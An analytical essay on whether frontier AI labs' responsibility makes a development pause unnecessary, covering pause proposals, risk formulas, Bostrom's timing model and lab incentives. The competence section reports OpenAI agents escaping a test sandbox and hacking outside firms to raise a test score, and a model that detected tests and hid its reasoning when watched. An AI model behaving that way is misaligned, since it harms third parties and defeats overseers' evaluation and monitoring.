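# Are leading AI labs responsible enough to make a pause unnecessary?

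## What do "responsible lab" and "pause" mean in this argument?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists four as the biggest: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is run by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is run by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Since 2023, researchers, activists and politicians have argued over whether these companies should pause. A pause means that they stop training models more capable than the ones they already have, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Supporters of a pause think the models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them.

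One reply to them rests on the character of the labs. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. The leading labs, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, are reasonably careful.
2. While careful labs do the building, the risk of carrying on stays low.
3. A pause costs time, and it may favour less careful developers, who would keep working or catch up.
4. So a pause is worth less than it seems.

Amodei comes closest to this position among the heads of the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that with the right choices the risks can become "very small". He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian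 states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

He has a lot at stake in that belief. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November 2026, less than two weeks before the essay came out, and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also defends only part of the argument. He wants slower development and binding law, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Accepting the full argument therefore requires more trust in the labs than the head of Anthropic himself asks for.

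Others deny that the labs are careful at all. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon wrote in September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He gave up money by leaving, so he is hard to dismiss as self-interested, though his view is still one insider's testimony.

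### Intention, competence and resistance to pressure

For the argument to work, a responsible lab must want to avoid serious harm, be able to avoid it, and do so even when caution means losing money or its lead. A lab can have one of these qualities and lack another.

A lab can have good intentions without being competent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which its founders set up to reduce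 the risks of AI.

Competent companies can fail under pressure. Boeing knew how to build aircraft, but pressure to catch up with Airbus led it to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses the case as a precedent for AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points to a related change that OpenAI made in 2025 to its frontier safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Under the new text, OpenAI might relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

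A lab may also be willing to spend money on caution without knowing how to make its product safe. When OpenAI found in 2026 that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, it held up its biggest training run for a few weeks, which Rodriguez calls expensive and admirable. Safety testers then found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, so it was willing to delay training but not to hold the release until the testers had an answer. Part of the problem was also the state of the science, which goodwill at a single company would not have fixed.

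The claim that the leading labs are careful requires more than one company to have all three qualities, so someone can be fairly confident about each quality in each lab but much less confident in the claim as a whole. For example, if a lab has a 90% chance of having each quality, and these chances are independent, it has about a 73% chance of having all three, and the chance that two such labs both do is about 53%. These figures are only illustrative, and assuming independence probably understates the combined chances, since leaders who sincerely fear an accident will tend to hire better safety staff.

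### Better than its rivals, or good enough for the stakes

Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "careful", which they don't state. They could mean that a lab is more careful than other developers, or that it is careful enough for a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

Amodei makes a relative case for Anthropic's existence. He writes that the company set out to lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He calls the mechanism the race to the top, in which a successful careful lab leads its competitors to copy its safety practices. For example, when a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits a tension, because the race to the top works best when the careful lab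 is at the front, and a lab at the front also speeds up the field.

thezvi grants that the hiring effect is real and still thinks the bargain a poor one, because Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". That is a judgement against an absolute standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that opened the present debate, set such a standard too: labs should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and shared protocols should make those systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

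The argument against a pause relies on both a relative and an absolute standard of responsibility. A pause could favour worse developers if the labs that stop are more careful than those that continue, even if both are careless. But the risk of continuing is low only if the labs are responsible enough in absolute terms, and even the most careful lab in the world might be running a risk that nobody should accept. Evidence that Anthropic behaves better than its competitors therefore supports the worry about who gains from a pause, but barely helps to show how large the risk is. Amodei makes the absolute claim when he says that the risks can become very small. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and gives no reason to expect that Anthropic would notice if it were false.

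### The 2023 letter and the disagreement over what a pause is

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, published its letter on 22 March 2023. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Existing systems would stay in use, and work on making them safer would continue. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories named in The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* include Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who now runs a frontier lab himself. The letter said that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

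Six months later, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about a pause on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users include many people worried about catastrophic risks. Scott Alexander reviewed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause was, and nobody would defend the six-month version that many of them had signed. Labs would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers would make one large jump at the end instead of several small steps, a problem known as compute overhang. The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would hurt exactly those companies. This last objection is the source of the responsible-lab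 argument's claim about who gains.

Quintin Pope thought the greatest danger from AI was the concentration of power, and he opposed regulation that would gather AI in a few large and supposedly safer corporations. David Manheim, who favoured a pause while governments set up a regulator, came away from the debate convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) to go well opposed pausing, and he thought most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he is right, the labs' record should be able to persuade people for or against a pause.

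The proposals differ in whom they bind. A unilateral pause binds only one lab or country, and is the most exposed to the worry about less careful rivals. In November 2026 Scott Alexander attacked the demand that labs "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which he defines as having no plan for what happens if the race continues. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi quotes this definition and disputes the attack. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied with a version that has a plan. A lab announces that it has stopped frontier training, moves its researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes if the others do not follow, which limits its losses to the period of the pause. Irving acknowledges that this is difficult because the lab must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and companies rarely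 act on such evidence.

A coordinated pause binds every developer able to build frontier models, by agreement or by law. In the version the 2023 debaters had in mind, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join. To the extent that such a pause holds, careful labs do not lose ground to careless ones. Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause, doubted that it would hold. She expected illegal labs to operate inside participating countries and the least safety-minded researchers to move to countries that had not joined.

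Proposals also differ in what ends the pause. Some set a fixed term. The first suggestion was six months, and Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a pause of about ten years, during which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make chips suited only to running existing ones. Other proposals would keep the pause in place until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's second statement, published in September 2025 with more than 134,000 signatures, asks for a ban on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

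An indefinite pause has no end date and no condition for ending, and people in the debate mostly raise it as something they fear. Matthew Barnett warned in 2023 that temporary bans tend to last, as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests did. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the worry strange, since a society that stopped developing something so useful would be unlikely to forget about it. Astral Codex Ten reports that most of the debaters expected any pause to be temporary, because better chips and methods would eventually let small machines train powerful AI. The length of a pause matters to the argument from responsible labs because the "time" lost could be six months or several decades, and the two call for very different amounts of trust in the alternative.

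### From pausing to pacing

In 2026 the labs began to ask for a slower pace. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays on the subject, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed its direction within nine hours.

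They were asking for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. It would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two spent studying today's models would be worthwhile. The AI writer Nathan Lambert raises a practical objection in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. He argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make pacing hard to enforce, though he still prefers it to a pause.

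The change of tone supports more than one reading. By endorsing a slowdown, the heads of the labs gave some evidence of good intentions. But the employees' petition says that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which amounts to admitting that the labs lack the third quality of a responsible actor. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected a different motive. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their own favour.

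By the end of 2026 there was still no binding limit on the pace of AI development. In August there were no formal agreements to slow down, only plans such as a White House scheme to vet frontier models before their wide release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Nautilus wrote in the autumn that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The labs work under their own safety frameworks. Rodriguez complains that each company draws its own lines, grades its own models and can redraw the lines whenever it likes. Most American AI law comes from the states, and politicians in Washington are arguing over whether a federal act should override it. For one such state law, California's SB 53, Anthropic wrote a compliance document separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that a lab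 will file one document for the law and keep another "for real".

The remaining check on development is the labs' own choice to slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September and that Anthropic has put off its next large training run until at least January. The alternative to a pause is therefore development that a few companies slow down when, and for as long as, they judge it necessary, rather than development at full speed.

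## How does trust in the labs change the value of a pause?

A small formula shows how much the value of a pause depends on trust in the labs. Let

- p be the chance of a catastrophe if development continues as it is going now;
- s be the share of that risk that a pause removes, for example because researchers learn to control the next models before anyone builds them;
- q be the chance that a less careful developer takes the lead during the pause;
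- p′ be the chance of a catastrophe if one does.

With a pause, the leading labs keep their lead with probability 1 − q, and the risk they pose shrinks to (1 − s)p. With probability q they lose the lead, and the risk becomes p′. A pause therefore lowers the total risk when

(1 − q)(1 − s)p + qp′ < p.

A pause that lowers the risk also delays cures, cheaper goods and the other benefits of better AI, so it is worthwhile only if the gain in safety outweighs the delay. The formula also assumes that safety research done during the pause doesn't help the less careful developer, which is probably too pessimistic if the labs publish that research.

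### A worked example

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a pause removes 30% of the risk, a careless developer has a 10% chance of taking the lead, and the risk is 20% if that happens. Someone who trusts the labs might put p at 5%, and someone who distrusts them might put it at 15%. The table also varies s and q but keeps p′ at 20%.

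| Case | p | s | q | Risk with a pause | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labs | 5% | 30% | 10% | 5.15% | +0.15 |
| Distrusted labs | 15% | 30% | 10% | 11.45% | −3.55 |
| Trusted labs, pause binds rivals | 5% | 30% | 2% | 3.83% | −1.17 |
| Distrusted labs waste the time | 15% | 10% | 10% | 14.15% | −0.85 |
| Trusted labs use the time well | 5% | 50% | 10% | 4.25% | −0.75 |

For someone who trusts the labs, the basic pause slightly increases the risk, because the careless rival adds 2 points (10% of 20%) while the pause removes only 1.85. For someone who distrusts them, the same pause cuts the risk by almost a quarter. The break-even value of p is qp′ / (q + s − qs), or about 5.4% here. Two people who expect a pause to have the same effects can therefore disagree about whether to have one because they trust the labs to different degrees.

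Trust also changes how much risk from rivals a person should tolerate. At p = 5%, a pause stops helping once the chance of a careless developer taking the lead passes about 9%. At p = 15%, it still helps until that chance passes about 47%. The worry about worse actors is therefore strong only for someone who trusts the current leaders. If the leaders are as dangerous as their rivals (p = p′), losing the lead adds no risk.

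A pause that also binds the labs' rivals helps even when the labs are trustworthy. With q at 2%, it cuts the trusted labs' risk from 5% to 3.83%. Trust in the labs is therefore mainly an argument against a pause that their competitors could ignore. Evidence about the size of the lead and who would inherit it is relevant to estimating q and p′.

### Trust can also strengthen the case for a pause

Trust in the labs lowers p in the formula, which supports the argument for carrying on, but it also raises s, because a careful lab would probably make better use of a pause. It would move researchers to safety work and share what they found, while a careless lab might spend the months preparing its next training run. With p at 5% and everything else as in the basic case, the pause starts to help once s passes one third. At s = 50% it lowers the risk by 0.75 points, nearly as much as it does when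 the labs are distrusted and waste the time.

Distrust, by contrast, raises p, which makes a pause more attractive, but much of that gain disappears if the labs would waste the time. With s at 10%, the break-even p rises from 5.4% to about 10.5%. Someone who thinks the labs are both dangerous and likely to waste a pause should focus mainly on setting conditions for how the labs use it.

Trustworthy labs are also more likely to keep to an agreement rather than run hidden projects, which leaves inspectors less to uncover. That makes a coordinated pause easier to reach and lowers q, so I would not read a good record at Anthropic or OpenAI as evidence against every pause.

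The labs' good character is easy to count twice, because p already includes the chance that they stop voluntarily. Anyone reassured by Amodei's promise to stop if necessary, or by OpenAI's training delay, should lower p accordingly, but cannot then use the same evidence as a further reason against a pause. Voluntary stopping also lowers s, since a compulsory pause adds little if the labs would have stopped at the same time anyway.

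For some people the labs' character hardly matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. On that view p and p′ are both close to 100%, and a kind and competent lab would fail at alignment much as a reckless one would. They want a global ban, and would probably see little value in a six-month pause because they expect little from six months of safety work. Character is also nearly irrelevant for someone who thinks alignment is easy, since almost any developer would then succeed. It matters most to people in between, who think careful developers would probably succeed and careless ones might not.

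### What a delay costs

A pause leaves more time for other disasters, some of which advanced AI might prevent. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it otherwise.

Scott Alexander estimated both sides of this trade in his 2023 review for Astral Codex Ten. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He put the chance that humanity without AI ends up dead or in steep decline within a century at more than 50%, mostly because of engineered diseases and social decay. Spread evenly, 50% over a century is about 0.7% a year. A one-year pause that lowers AI risk by 3.55 percentage points, as in the distrusted case, would easily outweigh that yearly risk, and one that lowers it by 0.85 points would barely do so. The 0.7%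 figure probably overstates the harm of a short pause, because Alexander expects these dangers to take a few generations to become critical and because decline is a smaller loss than extinction. He concludes that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot, and he worries more about long ones.

### How much safety a delay buys

The value of a pause depends on how fast safety research reduces danger, which is the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). Gan, an economist, models a lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger models, and researching safety. Gan assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and protects every later model.

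In the scenario, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% risk of permanently losing control on the way. If the lab stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan considers a plan in which the lab first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows its original development path. Because its computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to match the original pace, which leaves more for safety work. The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, so s in the formula is about 89%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

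I would not rely on that figure, because its inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan calculates that if this research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can both keep the monthly risk under the scenario's limit and finish before the rival catches up. The rival is only a deadline in the model, so a lab that finishes in time faces no danger of being overtaken.

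The model is more useful for comparing pauses of equal length. In one version of a pause, the lab stops all research and uses its chips to serve customers. Safety knowledge does not grow, and the AI models already in use still pose some danger each month. In another, the lab moves the computing power it had used to build stronger models into safety research. A law that only requires labs to stop training permits both.

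### Bostrom's model of the best delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent years warning that AI might destroy humanity, but his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed argument that long delays in launching superintelligence are usually a mistake. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He reasons that everyone alive today will die without some large medical advance, so refusing to build superintelligence is not safe either.

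His calculation counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that launching kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. If success brings only 20 extra years, the limit falls to one third.

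The more interesting version lets people wait while safety improves. Each year of waiting removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, but some people die before the benefits arrive. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ for the risk of launching today and r for the rate at which safety work reduces it. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

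t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is below 1. Roughly speaking, it pays to wait for as long as another year of safety work saves more lives in expectation than ordinary death takes. These are some of Bostrom's results:

| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
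| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk lengthens the best delay. Delays are longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress finishes the work soon, and when progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little. Bostrom then adds a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after launch, and aversion to gambling with one's life. These additions change individual results, sometimes by years. With all three, the best delay at 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress is 1.1 years.

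Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. In one of his scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) is five years away, and risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage lasts under four months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. If he is right about when safety work reduces risk fastest, that is a reason not to pause early, but it supports a pause near the end.

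Such advice places heavy demands on whoever is in charge at the end. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. In the same five-year scenario, with no prior knowledge of how dangerous the system is, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and roughly doubles the average wait, to three years. He notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A lab that launches on schedule after a failed test gets none of this benefit.

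The surgery comparison leaves out part of the problem of trust. Bostrom mentions that a patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon, but his models contain no choice of developer. If the labs would waste a delay, safety progress is slow, and launching at once may be optimal in the model. At 50% risk, the optimal wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, and zero if it removes 1%. A patient whose surgeon never improves would look for another one. For AI, that could mean using the delay to build a regulator or to put different people in charge.

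The model also seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of eight billion people. With 10% yearly safety progress, launching at once is better under the formula if the risk is below about 19%. With a 0.8% death rate, that threshold falls to about 6%, so waiting becomes the better choice at the illustrative 15% risk for distrusted labs. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so this correction matters most for delays of a few years, the kind most people in the pause debate have in mind.

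### Is a badly run pause an argument against pausing?

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Several are familiar from the 2023 debate, such as compute overhang, work moving to less careful developers, and a temporary ban that never ends. He adds that work might move into secret military programmes, governments might write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger, and enforcement might require oppressive surveillance.

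Most of these arguments are about how a pause is carried out. A pause that drives work to careless developers has a high q, and one that produces only paperwork has a low s. Those are reasons to design the pause better or to reject that particular proposal, but they don't show that a well-enforced pause would be worse than carrying on. Other items on the list, such as the delayed benefits and the longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced, would remain even if governments ran the pause perfectly.

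A reply to Bostrom has to include the chance of a botched pause, though, because nobody can guarantee a good one. Suppose, again for illustration, that a good pause has s = 30% and q = 2%, while a botched one has s = 0 and q = 25%, with p′ still at 20%. Attempting a pause then lowers the expected risk only if the chance of a good one is above about 76% with trusted labs, or about 23% with distrusted labs. People who distrust the labs can therefore reasonably support an attempt that they think will probably go badly. Continuing without a pause also depends on execution, since a low p assumes that the labs will follow their own safety policies under pressure.

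Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but it relies entirely on the leader's judgement and goodwill. Bostrom adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. He does not claim that his analysis supports any particular policy.

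### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice to count only people now alive. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. He also thinks most people would refuse a large risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, whatever the model implies. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, though the patient in the surgery comparison has not yet agreed to the operation. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

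In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, and that he was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means that his delays do not, on their own, settle when humanity should launch superintelligence.

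Another reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. At 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years. So a modest concern for future people is enough to remove the preference for speed.

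The people who run the labs are among those who stand to gain from an early success, which affects how far to trust them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Such actors might respond to safer methods by launching sooner, so the total risk may not fall. A lab head who fears dying in an AI catastrophe could still choose a launch date that is too early for everyone else.

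## Do the labs have reason to act responsibly?

People who trust the labs often point to the founders, several of whom worried about catastrophic AI years before they had a product to sell. That makes their fear hard to dismiss as marketing. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016. He and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

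But fear of AI doesn't always make people slow down. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, with the technology. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI over doubts of their own and started another company to build AI. Someone who expects a careless rival to cause a disaster has a reason to hurry. The founders' early worries are therefore good evidence of their intentions, but much weaker evidence of how they will behave when a competitor is close behind.

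The founders are also a shrinking share of the people involved. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. More than four in five of its employees therefore joined after 2024, when the company was already worth billions of dollars. Many of them may care about safety, but joining doesn't show that they do.

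### What a disaster would cost a lab

A lab that caused a catastrophe would probably lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus it filed to sell shares to the public that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

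The threat of lawsuits becomes a weaker motive as the possible disaster gets larger, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion. A precaution that costs $40 billion and removes the risk would be worthwhile for society but would lose money for the shareholders. Lawsuits therefore give labs good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but much less reason to prevent the disasters that supporters of a pause fear most.

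Insurers often make up for some of this, because they can charge careless clients more or refuse to cover them. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, thinks liability alone can make AI safe, but both want to keep it alongside regulation.

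Customers may not punish smaller failures much either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies, yet it was Anthropic that struggled relative to its competitors that quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz mainly blames model quality, saying that people disliked several of Anthropic's releases while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. One quarter is thin evidence, but it gives no sign that a serious security failure drove away OpenAI's customers.

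### The race to the top, step by step

If the market does not reward caution enough, a careful lab could try to change what the market rewards. This is the idea behind Amodei's "race to the top," in which a lab's responsible practice attracts recruits, who mention it to the companies they turned down, and those companies then adopt it. Amodei writes that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and that other labs can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

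Recruitment could give labs a strong reason to act responsibly, because top researchers are scarce. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that some receive eight- or nine-figure offers. A responsible practice that wins over a handful of them could therefore be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Holding back a new model can cost far more. Anthropic earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Even using second-quarter revenue, the lower of the last two quarters, that share is about $9 billion. Rivals therefore have good reason to copy practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing risk reports, and much less reason to copy a long delay.

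Mowshowitz argues that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice they don't care about, and rivals may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A rival that copies a practice to impress recruits may copy only the part they can see.

In his account of the mechanism, Amodei names no practice that spread this way, but the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two plausible cases. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order fits the theory, but an outside evaluation group now called METR was promoting such policies at the time, and the British government asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI and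 Google DeepMind might therefore have written their frameworks without Anthropic's example.

The clearer case of one lab copying another is from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. OpenAI quickly made the same commitment, and a voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI seems to have responded to a very public essay rather than to what recruits said, which suggests that publicity may spread good practices at least as well as hiring does.

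Labs can also follow each other in lowering safety standards. OpenAI's framework has allowed for this since 2025, and Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". How much the race to the top achieves depends on whether labs are more influenced by competitors' higher standards or their lower ones, and nobody has measured that.

A more basic difficulty is that, as Amodei admits, a leading lab speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has to build models good enough to attract researchers and customers, and rivals respond by building stronger ones. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a lab that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt that leading is worth the extra speed. If a lab in second place can still get others to improve their safety practices, it could accept somewhat less influence and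 put less pressure on everyone to go faster. To justify staying in front, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence reduces the danger by more than the extra speed adds to it.

### Can only profit-seekers stay at the frontier?

Another argument, which does not require anyone to be cynical or greedy, is that the founders' motives matter less than they appear to. Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and large investors can pay for, and they expect a return. A lab that repeatedly gives up profit for safety will lose its funding and fall behind, so the companies still at the frontier will be those that behave like profit-seekers, whatever their founders wanted.

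Anthropic's finances give the argument some support. By the end of September 2026, the company had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace. It can cancel some contracts, such as a deal to rent computing power from SpaceX, which it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. It must pay for others whether or not it uses the chips (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

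Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Amazon and Google, which both sell it computing power and resell its models, each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of its stock market listing. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other chip companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies like these gain when Anthropic's models improve and when it buys more chips to build them.

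But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, almost twice the $69.8 billion of commitments that fall due within a year. It was also close to breaking even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its much larger reported losses mostly reflect an accounting charge on debt that converts into shares. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model for a few months, and investors who want their money back cannot easily rush it.

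Anthropic would find a pause of several years much harder to survive. It would still have to pay for computing power it had ordered for stronger models, while its existing models lost value. Yeni Şafak cites estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months, and that the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt similar ones.

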